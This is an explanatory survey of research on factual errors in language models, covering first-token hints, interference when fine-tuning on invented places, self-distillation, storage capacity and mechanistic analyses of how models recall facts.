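A much smaller hint also corrects many errors. Sok and colleagues wrote the first token of the right answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. They tested 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion weights. Their main results cover only questions whose answers have at least two tokens, so that the hint doesn't give away the whole answer.

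On English questions, the cue corrected between 22% and 49% of each model's errors, and more than 40% in all but the three least accurate models. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected about the same share of them. It also made some correct answers wrong, from 4% in the best models to 37% in the smallest, but overall accuracy still rose in every model. Starting the reply with a random token lowered accuracy in all 16 models. A plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy in the two Llama models the researchers checked.

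A correct answer after a hint doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact. If someone asks which city hosted the 1900 Olympics and hints that it starts with "P", a model can guess Paris. Part of the benefit comes from the information in the hint, because longer first tokens helped more. In Russian, where the first token is often a single letter, the hint raised the largest Qwen model's accuracy by only 4 percentage points, compared with 18 on the same questions in English.

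Sok and colleagues first compared the cue with step-by-step reasoning, which gives no hint of the answer. They had two Llama models reason through each question 16 times. The cue corrected about 60% of the errors on questions that reasoning solved at least once, and 27% to 34% of the others. This suggests the cue works best on facts the model can reach on its own. Sok and colleagues describe one success in 16 as Calderon and colleagues' criterion for encoded facts, but the original criterion is stricter. It requires the model to answer a separate question correctly with the source passage, and to be right more often than wrong.

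The crossed-cue control is a more direct test. It uses questions for which the right first token was not among the model's likely candidates, because these are the cases where the cue is most likely to act only as information. The researchers paired questions that call for the same type of answer, such as a location. The model answered each question twice, once with the right first token and once with its partner's. For example, if one question asks where the 1900 Olympics were held (Paris) and the other has the answer London, the model answers each question once with "P" and once with "L".

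This design cancels out the effect of the tokens themselves, because each token is right for one question and wrong for the other. The main comparison covers only cases where the model had given the two tokens probabilities within a factor of about 2.7 of each other. If the cue only provided information, the model should continue a right start and a wrong one with equal confidence.

The models changed their answers about equally often whether the cue was the start of the right answer or of a wrong one. Llama 3.1 8B did so on 74% of questions after a right start and 78% after a wrong one, so a changed answer doesn't show that the model recognised the cue. But the four models tested continued the right start more confidently than the wrong one on 60% to 67% of questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

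This preference is modest. If a model recognised the right start in some cases and performed at chance in the rest, these figures would imply recognition in 20% to 33% of cases. The preference could also come from partial knowledge. A model that had stored only the fact that the 1900 Games took place in France might be more confident after "P" than after "L". When the researchers matched the types of answer more finely for one model, for example by pairing cities with cities, the preference weakened only slightly.

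Even if models can recognise the right start to an answer, trying every letter and digit as the first character improved Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy only slightly. Sok and colleagues had the model answer each question 36 times, once for each of the 26 letters and ten digits, beginning each time with its most likely token starting with that character. At least one of the 36 answers was right for 64% of questions, but picking the answer to which the model gave the highest probability raised accuracy from 50.0% to 52.2%.

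The trouble is that the right first character has to compete with the model's original answer. On questions where the model had begun with the wrong character, it continued from the right one more confidently than from a typical alternative in 83% of cases, but more confidently than from its own wrong one in only 40%. For example, a model that wrongly answers "Happy Mondays" may be more confident in "Oasis" than in most other bands, but still more confident in "Happy Mondays".

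### Right answers that almost win

The probabilities at the first token can show how close the right answer came. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, added up the probability of every token that could begin it:

support = P(first way of starting the answer) + P(second way) + …

In one case, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, which has several accepted names. The model split about half the probability among the first tokens of those names, giving "Saint" 0.24, "C" 0.13 and "St" 0.12. It answered wrongly because the most likely single token was "Mos", with 0.31.

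Yeom and colleagues call an error a commitment failure if the right answer had a probability of at least 0.2 at this point. Across nine models, 16% to 47% of errors were commitment failures, and the share rose with model size.

Most of these cases are weak evidence of a stored fact. In about 80% of them, the model started with a correct token and then went wrong, for example by answering "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" does not mean the model was close to saying "Adam Smith". The stricter cases, where the model picked a different first token despite substantial support for the right answer, made up only 3% to 10% of all errors.

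Grading may also have inflated the larger figure. Yeom and colleagues marked an answer wrong unless it contained one of the listed names exactly, and by this measure Llama 3.1 70B got 45% of questions right. Sok and colleagues used a language model as the grader, and the same model got 91% right on one of the two question sets and 54% on the other. The prompts differed, but some of the errors Yeom and colleagues counted were probably right answers in an unlisted form. Such answers often begin with a right token, so they would look like commitment failures. Only 7% of the errors in Sok and colleagues' data began with the first token of the right answer.

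In the strict cases, the average probability of the wrong first token rose from 0.33 in the smallest Llama model tuned to answer questions to 0.49 in the largest. In the versions without this tuning, it rose only from 0.26 to 0.33. This post-training seems to make large models more decisive, whether they are right or wrong. In the largest tuned models, nearly all of the right answer's probability was usually on one token, but a wrong token had more.

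### What the spread of answers suggests

Outsiders who cannot see a model's probabilities can estimate them by asking the same question many times. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) uses repeated answers to sort errors into types. A model may give the same wrong answer nearly every time, alternate between two competing answers, or give many different answers.

Scattered answers to a repeated question suggest that the fact is missing, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for the same person. Repeating the same wrong answer is consistent with overshadowing. If the model mostly alternates between two answers and one is right, it has probably encoded the fact, but the other answer is about equally strong.

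However, a model can repeat a wrong answer for several reasons. It may have learned a falsehood from its training data, or its answer may merely follow a convention, as with the invented package names that recurred in all ten runs. Orgad and colleagues also report cases in which a model's hidden states favour the right answer while its output is consistently wrong.

A few attempts can miss a fact that the model has stored weakly. If the right answer has a 5% probability on each attempt, it has only a 34% chance of appearing at least once in eight attempts.

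Simhi and colleagues dealt with this uncertainty by leaving out the unclear cases. They asked each question six times and kept only the facts that a model got right every time or never. They then asked again about the facts the model had always got right, using four prompts. One asked for factual and precise answers. Another added a personal request from an invented character. A third, which contained typing errors, described a weak student called Bob who needed only half marks. The last began with three wrong answers to other questions, such as helium for the element with the symbol H.

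The models got between 4% and 24% of these reliable facts wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the setting. The wrong examples caused the most errors, but even the plain request for factual answers led to errors on 4% to 12% of the facts. Some of those may have been grading errors, because this request came with one example of a short answer instead of three, so more replies may have run past the five-token limit.

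It is less certain whether the facts that a model never got right are missing. Simhi and colleagues treat them as missing, but many might count as encoded by Calderon and colleagues' standard. With an added instruction to be factual, the model still got almost none of them right, whereas passages, reasoning and first tokens correct many errors. These results are compatible because the instruction contains no information about the subject and doesn't give the model much more time to compute.

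Stable wrong answers can also be confident. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes errors that a model makes with high certainty even though it can answer a similar prompt correctly. *HACK* (2025) sorts errors by both certainty and knowledge, because a model's certainty doesn't reliably show whether it has the fact.

### Whether rare facts are lost in noise

These results seem to conflict with the theory behind the formula that Smith and colleagues fitted to invented references. In that theory, rare facts leave signals too weak to exceed the leakage from other facts. Calderon and colleagues argue instead that strong models have encoded most rare facts and only have trouble retrieving them.

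A simple calculation suggests that both descriptions could fit the same weak memory. Suppose a model gives every possible answer a score, and leakage adds random noise to each one. The right answer also gets a bonus of twice the noise's standard deviation. With 1,000 possible answers, the right one scores highest only about 12% of the time, because the noise usually lifts at least one wrong answer above it. With four possible answers and the same bonus, the right one scores highest 82% of the time.

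On this view, noise can keep a model from recalling a fact when the question is open, but the model may still recall it with a hint. A multiple-choice question leaves only three competing answers. Supplying the first token of the answer rules out every answer that starts differently, and a passage or a list of related facts makes most of the remaining ones implausible. Encoding would then be a matter of degree, and the share of facts counted as encoded would depend on the strength of the hint.

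If the noise account is right, models should also do somewhat worse on rare facts even with a strong hint. Gemini 3 Pro did, failing the passage questions for 5.5% of rare facts and 0.5% of popular ones. The account explains the results on reverse questions less well. If the reverse link were simply weaker, reverse questions should have stayed slightly harder than forward ones in multiple-choice form, but most models did better on them. Perhaps the wrong options were easier to reject, or the models used the link in the forward direction.

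Studies also differ in which facts they count as rare. The least-viewed fifth of these pages are still Wikipedia articles, which other websites often copy, while the birthdays in the argument by Kalai and colleagues appear only once in the training text. A model could encode nearly all of these Wikipedia facts and almost none of the birthdays. Model size also matters, since Gemma 3 4B failed to encode more than half of the same Wikipedia facts. For small models and very obscure facts, the older explanation that the fact is missing may still be right.

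## What training on made-up facts shows about interference

When a model confuses two papers or two bands, there are several possible causes. The two may have similar hidden states, but they probably also appear in similar sentences, and one is usually more common than the other. Researchers can separate these causes by training a model on made-up facts. A model cannot already know that "Bergadena" is in Greece, and the researchers decide how many such facts it learns and how closely the names resemble real ones. If they change only the names and the model forgets more of what it knew, the names caused the extra forgetting.

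### Invented cities and random identifiers

Kaplan and colleagues began with real facts. They asked Qwen 2.5, a model with 1.5 billion weights, each question 20 times with different worked examples in the prompt, and kept only the facts it got right every time or never. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 facts of each kind. Its accuracy on other facts it had always got right rose to 93% as it learned the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. This is the drop of about 15 points mentioned earlier.

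The timing suggests that the new facts did the damage, but it doesn't show how. To find out, the researchers replaced them with facts about invented places. Some places had spliced, name-like labels such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They assigned each place to a real country at random, with about the same number of places per country. The training sets ranged from 1,000 to 1,000,000 new facts.

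The model learned all the new facts in every case, but how many old facts it lost depended on the names. A million name-like places lowered accuracy on old facts by 39 percentage points, while identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points, however many there were. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented or random ones made little difference. A million name-like places still lowered accuracy by 38 to 41 points, and a million identifiers lowered it by about 4.

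To see whether the degree of resemblance matters, the researchers made two intermediate sets by replacing one or two tokens of each name-like place with random ones. They trained the model on 10,000 facts of each type:

| Names of the new places | Average cosine similarity to real cities | Average probability of being a city, according to a classifier | Accuracy lost on old facts |
|---|---|---|---|
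| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 29% | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 50% | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 62% | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 71% | 10.3 points |

The similarities come from the model's hidden states before fine-tuning, so the new training cannot have produced them. The classifier also used those hidden states and gave real cities an average of 91%.

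This is strong evidence that resemblance between new and old subjects causes forgetting, but it is less clear which kind of resemblance matters. Replacing tokens makes a name look less like a city's, but it also removes spelling that the name shares with real places. Training on facts about "Bergadena" might disturb the facts about Bergamo because both sound like Italian cities, or just because both start with "Berg".

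The model may instead have learned to treat the country of any city as arbitrary, after a million training examples that pair city-like names with arbitrary countries. Identifiers would not teach it this, because they don't look like cities. The average losses cannot distinguish this explanation from interference between particular places, but the wrong answers could help. If particular places interfere with one another, the model should tend to put Bergamo in whichever country it learned for Bergadena and other similar names. If it has learned to treat countries as arbitrary, its wrong answers should show no such link.

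### Why overlapping keys would cause forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues explain their results with an associative memory, a simple model of storage that *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) applies to both attention and feed-forward weights. Each subject has a key k, a list of numbers that represents it inside the network, and each answer has a list of numbers u. To store a fact, the memory multiplies every number in u by every number in k, which gives a grid of products written u kᵀ. It adds the grids for all facts into one matrix:

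W = u(Italy) k(Milan)ᵀ + u(Greece) k(Athens)ᵀ + u(Spain) k(Seville)ᵀ + …

To look up Milan, the memory multiplies W by Milan's key. Each stored fact then contributes its answer in proportion to the overlap between its own key and Milan's:

W k(Milan) = [k(Milan)·k(Milan)] u(Italy) + [k(Athens)·k(Milan)] u(Greece) + [k(Seville)·k(Milan)] u(Spain) + …

The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results. For lists of length 1, this is the cosine similarity. If all the keys were at right angles to each other, every overlap except Milan's with itself would be zero, and the result would contain only Italy. When the keys overlap, the result also contains some Greece and some Spain. The memory's output is the country whose list best matches this mixture.

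Fine-tuning adds to the same matrix. A training step on the fact that Bergadena is in Greece changes it by

ΔW = η [u(Greece) − ū] k(Bergadena)ᵀ

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The term ū is the average of all the answers' lists, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each answer. The step therefore strengthens Greece and weakens whatever the model expected instead. For Milan, it changes the score of any answer y by

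change = η u(y)·[u(Greece) − ū] × k(Bergadena)·k(Milan)

Everything before the multiplication sign is the size of the update, which doesn't depend on Milan's key. The rest is the overlap between the two places' keys. A fact about "Loc_fcfb46ee" produces just as large an update, but it has little effect on Milan if the two keys hardly overlap.

If the answers' lists have length 1 and are at right angles, the formula becomes simpler. Greece gains on Italy, as the answer for Milan, by

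gain = η (1 − p(Greece) + p(Italy)) × overlap

where p is the probability the model currently gives each country for Bergadena. As the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, p(Greece) approaches 1, p(Italy) approaches 0, and the push on Milan fades. This would explain why the losses levelled off once the model had learned the new facts.

Suppose that, for Milan, Italy scores 0.6 higher than Greece, and that each new fact about a place in Greece reduces this lead by 0.1 times the overlap. With an overlap of 0.7, each fact reduces the lead by 0.07, so Italy is still ahead by 0.04 after eight facts, and the ninth puts Greece ahead. With an overlap of 0.1, each fact reduces the lead by only 0.01, so changing the answer takes more than sixty facts. None of these facts needs to be more common than the fact about Milan, whereas in overshadowing the winning fact is the more common one.

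The illustration assumes that every new fact names Greece, but the experiment mixed countries, so the pushes partly cancelled. Nine facts about nine different countries would give Greece at most one push of 0.07, and any new place in Italy would strengthen the right answer. When pushes point in random directions, their total grows with the square root of their number, so a hundred times as many facts produce about ten times the total push.

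Kaplan and colleagues' full formula takes this into account. The chance of losing a fact rises as the following ratio falls:

m / (η √(S/d))

Here m is the right answer's lead before fine-tuning, d is the number of dimensions, and S is the sum of the squared overlaps between the old subject and all the new ones. The derivation assumes that the new facts all have different answers and that none of them shares the old fact's answer. Neither assumption holds when the answers are countries, so the researchers use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much forgetting they cause.

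### How well the explanation fits

One prediction is that a model should lose facts more easily if they started with a small lead. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with facts that Qwen had got right on only some of the 20 screening prompts. After the original fine-tuning on real facts, accuracy on these less reliable facts fell by about 21 points, compared with 13 for the reliable ones. Two larger models showed the same pattern.

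Facts that were never the model's top answer in the screening are an exception. Accuracy on these started at about 15% and stayed close to that when the training set included new facts, but fell to about 5% when the training set contained only facts the model already knew. Fine-tuning can evidently suppress weakly stored facts even when it adds no new ones.

The measured similarities also fit the formula less well than the table suggests. Random identifiers had an average similarity of 0.45 to real cities. If this figure were the overlap in the formula, S would be at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000, for a million identifiers. For ten thousand name-like places, S could not exceed 10,000, even if every one had an overlap of 1 with the old subject. The formula would then predict much more forgetting from the million identifiers, but they caused a loss of at most about 4 points, compared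 with 10.3 for the ten thousand names.

The overlap that matters may be much smaller at some other layer. Alternatively, all hidden states may share a large common part, which would make any two look similar. Learning a new fact would then shift the model's answers about every old place through this common part. But since each country had about the same number of invented places, these shifts would largely cancel, and only the overlap between particular places would do lasting damage.

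The formula treats keys as fixed, but the hidden states of real places also moved during training. The researchers measured this movement at the middle layer as 1 minus the cosine similarity between a place's hidden state before and after. It reached about 5% early in training with either kind of new name, probably because the model was learning the question format. It stayed there when the new names were identifiers but rose to about 11% when they were name-like.

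Real places also changed position relative to one another and moved away from the invented places. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model gathers the new places into separate clusters and pushes their neighbours aside. So the idea that new facts pile up on a fixed key for Milan is at best a partial explanation.

### Learning new facts while keeping the old ones

The most effective remedy that Kaplan and colleagues tried is self-distillation, which discourages the model from changing its predictions. They first trained the model briefly on facts it already knew, so that it learned the question format, and saved a copy. They then trained it on the full set, including new facts, to minimise

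total loss = prediction loss + λ × divergence from the saved copy

The prediction loss is the usual penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved from those of the saved copy, and λ sets how much the divergence counts. With self-distillation, accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points from its peak, compared with 15 without it. The model still learned 93% of the new facts, compared with 95% under ordinary fine-tuning.

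Methods that restrict changes to the weights worked much less well than self-distillation. The best of them left accuracy on old facts at 83%, compared with 91% for self-distillation and 78% for ordinary fine-tuning. The associative memory explains the difference. Limiting the size of an update has the same effect whether or not the new subject resembles a known one such as Milan. Self-distillation instead limits changes to the predictions, which directly counteracts increases in the probability of wrong countries.

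A test with 10,000 name-like places supports this explanation. When the researchers applied the divergence penalty only to the 76 tokens to which the saved copy gave the highest probability at each position, the loss on old facts was about 3 points. Applying it to 76 random tokens instead gave a loss of about 10 points, the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. The likely tokens would include the countries that compete with the right answer.

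Self-distillation also kept the movement of hidden states near 5%, which Kaplan and colleagues take as further evidence that interference causes the forgetting. This evidence is weaker than that from the experiments with names, because self-distillation penalizes changed predictions and so would also suppress a habit of guessing. Its success therefore does not show what would have changed the predictions without the penalty.

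Self-distillation also helped in a more realistic test, which used 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses that mention facts only in passing. Accuracy on reliable facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 points below with self-distillation. These figures come from only 229 questions, so each question is worth about 0.4 points.

### Facts that disappear and return

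Experiments with invented biographies help show whether a fact lost during fine-tuning is gone from the weights or still stored but inaccessible, because researchers can follow each fact from the moment a model learns it. Accuracy after fine-tuning cannot distinguish between the two.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies that gave each person six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested each fact in a sentence pattern not used for that person in training, so the models could not answer correctly by repeating a memorised sentence.

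The models learned in three phases. They first learned how common each answer was, for example which cities often appear as birthplaces. Their performance then plateaued at the level achievable without information about individuals, and the length of this plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people. They learned who was born where only after the plateau. A model on the plateau can give a plausible city as someone's birthplace without having stored anything about that person.

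Zucchet and colleagues found that during the plateau, the model learns to attend to the person's name. They tested this by giving a new model the attention patterns of one that had passed the plateau, and the plateau disappeared. When they fine-tuned a trained model on new people, it quickly lost facts about the old ones. They attribute this loss to corrupted memories in the feed-forward layers.

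Some of this loss may be temporary. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) split the possible answers for each attribute in half. They trained a model on two groups of invented people, each with answers from a different half, until it knew all their facts. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from the second half.

The model's recall of the first group collapsed before it had learned the new facts. Recall then partly recovered, although no fact about that group reappeared in training, but later declined slowly and did not recover again. When the new answers came from both halves instead, recall of both groups declined slowly without collapsing.

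Palit and colleagues reproduced this in an associative memory where each key has a part shared by all subjects and a part of its own:

k = √α × (shared part) + √(1 − α) × (own part)

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys share. Because all the new answers come from the second half, every training step pushes in much the same direction through the shared part. This makes answers from the second half more likely for everyone, including people whose right answers are in the first half. The model then gives one of the new people's cities as the home of a person from Boston.

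Recovery depends on normalisation, which rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. As the shared push grows, rescaling shrinks the part that distinguishes one person from another. At first this also helps with the new people, because their individual parts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the right answers, shrinking those parts does harm, so further training removes the shared push and many of the old facts become readable again. But small pushes between particular people keep building up and cause the slow decline.

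To check this, the researchers averaged the change in answer scores across people in the first group and subtracted that average from each person's scores. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. The model had still encoded most of these facts at its lowest point, so its errors there were mainly recall failures.

Palit and colleagues found something similar in OLMo 2 1B, a model trained on ordinary text. When they fine-tuned it on invented people with random employers and cities, its recall of known facts collapsed and then recovered. When they used real products whose manufacturers it did not know, recall never recovered. They suggest that this is because the type of product partly predicts the type of manufacturer, so the shared push stays useful and training does not remove it. In both cases, removing the single strongest direction from each change to the weights restored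 most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction had no effect.

Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with real countries drew the new answers from the same set as the old ones, so the shared push should have been small. The way real places shifted relative to one another also looks more like the slow, lasting damage. Removing the strongest direction from those weight changes would show how much of the 39-point loss came from facts the model still stored but could not retrieve.

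### How much a model can store

A model could also lose old facts because it has no room for new ones. Room is measured in bits, and recording which of K equally likely answers is correct takes log₂K bits, or about 3.32 bits for ten answers.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates from controlled training data that a model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, more than the paper's estimate for the facts in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates a higher limit of about 3.6 bits per weight for GPT-family models, and finds that memorisation stops growing once a model reaches it.

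The figures come from different kinds of data and depend on how the models were trained. In *Physics of Language Models*, showing models each fact 100 times instead of 1,000 halved their capacity to about 1 bit per weight. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained small models on random facts, showing each fact up to 40,000 times and searching widely for the best training settings. They found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per weight for all but the smallest sets of facts.

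At the largest size, 99% of those weights were in the table that gives each name its own list of numbers. With the full search for settings, the number of weights needed outside this table grew much more slowly than the number of facts. When the researchers tuned only two settings, as some earlier studies had, it grew faster than the number of facts. A model that seems unable to store more facts may therefore just be poorly trained.

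Given these figures, a simple lack of storage space probably doesn't explain what Kaplan and colleagues saw. If there are about 200 possible countries, each new fact takes 7.6 bits, so a million facts take 7.6 million bits. At 2 bits per weight, their model could hold 3 billion bits. Storing the eight random characters of every identifier as well, at 4 bits per character, would bring the total to about 40 million bits, or 1.3% of the model's capacity.

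However, earlier training may already have used most of a model's capacity. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared two small models with 6 million weights, both trained on English and then fine-tuned on Spanish. One had seen 20 tokens of text per weight and the other 17,000. The researchers penalised changes in the models' predictions on text the models had generated themselves, a method similar to self-distillation. With this penalty, the model trained on less text learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but the other could improve at Spanish only by losing some of its English. Some small models in practical use have seen up to 60,000 tokens per weight, so they may have little capacity left.

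If Kaplan and colleagues' model had been full, training it on a million identifiers should have done widespread damage to the facts it already knew, and it did not. But the test covered only old facts that the model knew reliably, so it could not detect the loss of rarer facts, which a full model might lose first.

### Errors from compression

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, worked out how often a model with too little memory must be wrong, however well it uses that memory. They imagine N questions, each with one of K answers assigned at random. The model sees the answers to M of them and can keep B bits. If it spreads its memory evenly over everything it has seen, then

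error rate ≥ (M/N) × δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

In the first term, δ(B/M) is the lowest possible error rate on facts stored with B/M bits each. It is zero when each fact gets at least log₂K bits, and rises towards the error rate of guessing as the memory per fact shrinks. The second term is the error from guessing on questions the model has never seen.

With 5,000 questions, ten possible answers and 160 bits, a model can store about 48 facts perfectly. The formula gives these minimum error rates:

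| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Errors on facts seen | Errors on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.20 | 1.1% | 89.1% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3% | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 78.7% | 85.5% |

As the model sees more facts, it gets more of them wrong, but its error rate over all questions falls because it guesses blindly less often. A model could also keep 48 facts intact and ignore the rest. Limited capacity therefore does not make additional data harmful unless the new facts also damage the old ones, for example through interference.

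The calculation assumes that the model doesn't need to store the questions, which favours the model. It also assumes that the answers have no structure that would make them easier to compress. Because the answers are random, no wrong answer is closer to the truth than another. The formula therefore predicts how often a model errs, but not that its errors will tend to be near misses.

Wang and colleagues also taught language models random names paired with digits from 0 to 9. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights. As the number of facts grew, the error rate on the training facts rose towards the 90% expected from guessing. With a larger adapter, the rise began at a larger number of facts. One model began to get paraphrased questions wrong at a smaller number of facts than direct questions, so a model may recall a fact stored too weakly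 in only some contexts.

These results are consistent with a storage limit, but they do not rule out interference. A larger adapter gives the model both more room and more ways to keep similar keys apart. To distinguish the two explanations, the experiment would need to vary the similarity of the names as well as their number, as Kaplan and colleagues did.

### Similar neighbours among real facts

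In *The Price of Meaning*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) argue that any memory that finds items by similarity of meaning must have some interference. As evidence from a language model, they report that Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on real trivia questions fell steadily as the number of similar sentences in a sample of Wikipedia rose, from 100% for questions with fewer than 50 such sentences to 11.3% for those with more than 1,000.

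Barman and colleagues did not control for popularity, although their 14,000 questions are the same ones that earlier work used to show that models do better on popular subjects. They counted neighbours with a separate program that compares the meanings of texts. This program may match a question about an obscure film to sentences about any film, and so find a great many neighbours, while a famous name may narrow the matches. If so, the questions with the most neighbours would also be about the least popular subjects. The opposite could equally be true, since Wikipedia has more sentences about popular subjects, and then popularity would hide some of the interference.

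The type of question matters too, because questions about film directors may have more neighbours than questions about capital cities and also be harder for other reasons. A fairer test would compare questions that ask for the same relation about equally popular subjects and differ only in their number of neighbours. The researchers don't report how many questions were in each group, so the perfect score may come from only a few. They also declare a financial interest in a company, Dynamis Labs.

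## What happens inside a model when it gives a near-miss answer

"Happy Mondays" is the wrong band, but it comes from the right city and almost the right years, so a model that gives this answer has used something it learned. To find the step that failed, researchers record the hidden states while a model answers, then block or replace parts of the computation and see how the answer changes. This requires access to the model's weights, and most models in these studies have fewer than 10 billion parameters.

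### How a model recalls a fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 and GPT-J complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". These are old models, from 2019 and 2021, but most later work starts from the sequence of three steps that the team proposed:

1. Early feed-forward blocks add information about the subject to the hidden state at its last token, "Music", where the model has first read the whole name.
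2. The relation, "is owned by", reaches the final position, where the model will produce the next token.
3. Attention at the final position extracts the answer, "Apple", from the subject's hidden state.

For the first step, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts a hidden state from the middle of the network into tokens as if it came from the last layer. For the American football player Joe Montana, GPT-J's top tokens included "NFL", "quarterback" and "football". In the later layers, nearly half of a subject's top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. Switching off ten early feed-forward blocks in a row cut this share by about 88% in GPT-2, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

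For the other two steps, the researchers stopped the final position from attending to parts of the sentence. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, and blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%. The other words mattered at earlier layers than the subject did, which suggests that information about the relation reaches the final position before information about the subject.

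In 68% of GPT-2's sentences, the right answer was the top token in the output of at least one attention layer. The same answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state. Attention therefore selects one fact from the many that the model has gathered about the subject.

### Failures of enrichment and extraction

Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers, but their sequence of steps suggests how errors could arise. If the first step fails, the model has information about the kind of answer needed but little about the subject, so it may output a popular example of that kind. If information about the relation is not passed on, the model may output a true fact about the subject that answers some other question. If extraction fails, it may output a related fact of the right kind, which would be a near miss.

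In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for enrichment and extraction failures in Llama-2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. They collected about 80,000 sentences with the answer missing, such as "The capital city of France is". They applied the logit lens to what each feed-forward block added at the subject's last token. If the right answer was among the top 1% of tokens in at least one layer, they called the error an extraction failure, and otherwise an enrichment failure.

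Extraction failures made up 78% of the errors in Llama-2, 70% in Pythia and 33% in GPT-J. To test whether extraction and enrichment failures had different causes, the researchers added random noise to the subject and kept the cases where this made the right answer more likely than the wrong one. They swapped the outputs of single components between the noisy and original runs. Swapping early feed-forward outputs had the most effect on enrichment failures, while swapping late attention outputs had the most effect on extraction failures.

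Noise made the model prefer the right answer in 55% of attempts on extraction failures and 14% on enrichment failures, as we would expect if the right answer was already closer to being preferred in extraction failures. Yu and colleagues report slightly higher average uncertainty in extraction failures, although they write that models were less certain in enrichment failures.

An extraction failure by this test is weak evidence that the model has encoded the fact. The top 1% of Llama-2's vocabulary is 320 tokens, and the right answer needs to appear there in only one of 32 layers. If the rankings were random and independent across layers, the right answer would meet this threshold more than a quarter of the time. A name that merely sounds Italian could also put "Italy" among the top 320 tokens.

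### Answers as sums of weak contributions

*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) argues that extraction is less selective than the three-step sequence suggests. Because a hidden state is a running total, researchers can calculate how much each component adds to the score of any token. Chughtai and colleagues did this for 106 short prompts, mainly in Pythia-2.8B, and found that several components each raise the score of the right answer, along with the scores of many wrong ones.

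Each attention layer has several heads, which work in parallel and can draw on different words. Some heads attend mainly to the subject and add facts about it regardless of the question. When the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of these heads still raises the score of "basketball". Other heads attend mainly to the relation and raise the scores of many countries, whoever the subject is. Mixed heads do both, and feed-forward blocks at the final position also raise the scores of many answers of the right kind. The right answer has the highest score because both the subject and the relation contribute to it.

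The invented scores below show how this could work for "The Colosseum is in the country of":

| Possible answer | Support from subject | Support from relation | Total | Total with a quarter of the subject support | Total with a quarter of the relation support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2.0 | 2.0 | **4.0** | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Rome | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 | 0.8 | **3.2** |
| Spain | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | **2.8** | 0.7 |

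Italy has the highest total, although it is not the top answer from either source. If the model has little information about the subject, it names a popular country, and if the relation has too little effect, it names a city instead.

A wrong answer can also get support from both sources. A model asked where Barack Obama was born may answer "Chicago", which is a city and is closely linked to Obama. "Happy Mondays" would similarly get support as a band and as part of the Manchester scene. Such an error can occur even when every component is adding what it usually adds and the model hasn't mixed up two stored facts.

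These predictions about errors are inferences, because Chughtai and colleagues kept only prompts where the right answer was among the model's top ten tokens. They do report that both kinds of wrong answer, other facts about the subject and other answers to the relation, often rank high too. They also suggest a partial explanation for the reversal curse, which is that a head that reads "Oasis" and adds "Boardwalk" does not help the model get from "Boardwalk" to "Oasis".

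### Newer tests on wrong answers

If near misses are sums of ordinary contributions, a model should produce some wrong answers in the same way as right ones. Cheang, Chan and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), using 12,293 prompts on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They blocked attention to the subject of each prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, meaning that the model had relied on something it linked with the subject, such as "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace. They called the remaining errors unassociated, such as "Portland" for someone the model has no information about.

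Associated errors followed nearly the same path through the network as correct answers, while the subject had much less influence on unassociated errors. This result is partly circular, because the researchers had sorted the errors by attention to the subject. But the pattern also appeared when they corrupted the hidden states at the subject and at the final position, and they hadn't used those states to sort the errors.

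Associated errors occurred mostly with well-known subjects. In Llama, they made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular. Classifiers that use Llama's internal signals to detect errors scored 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated errors, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether its answer is true.

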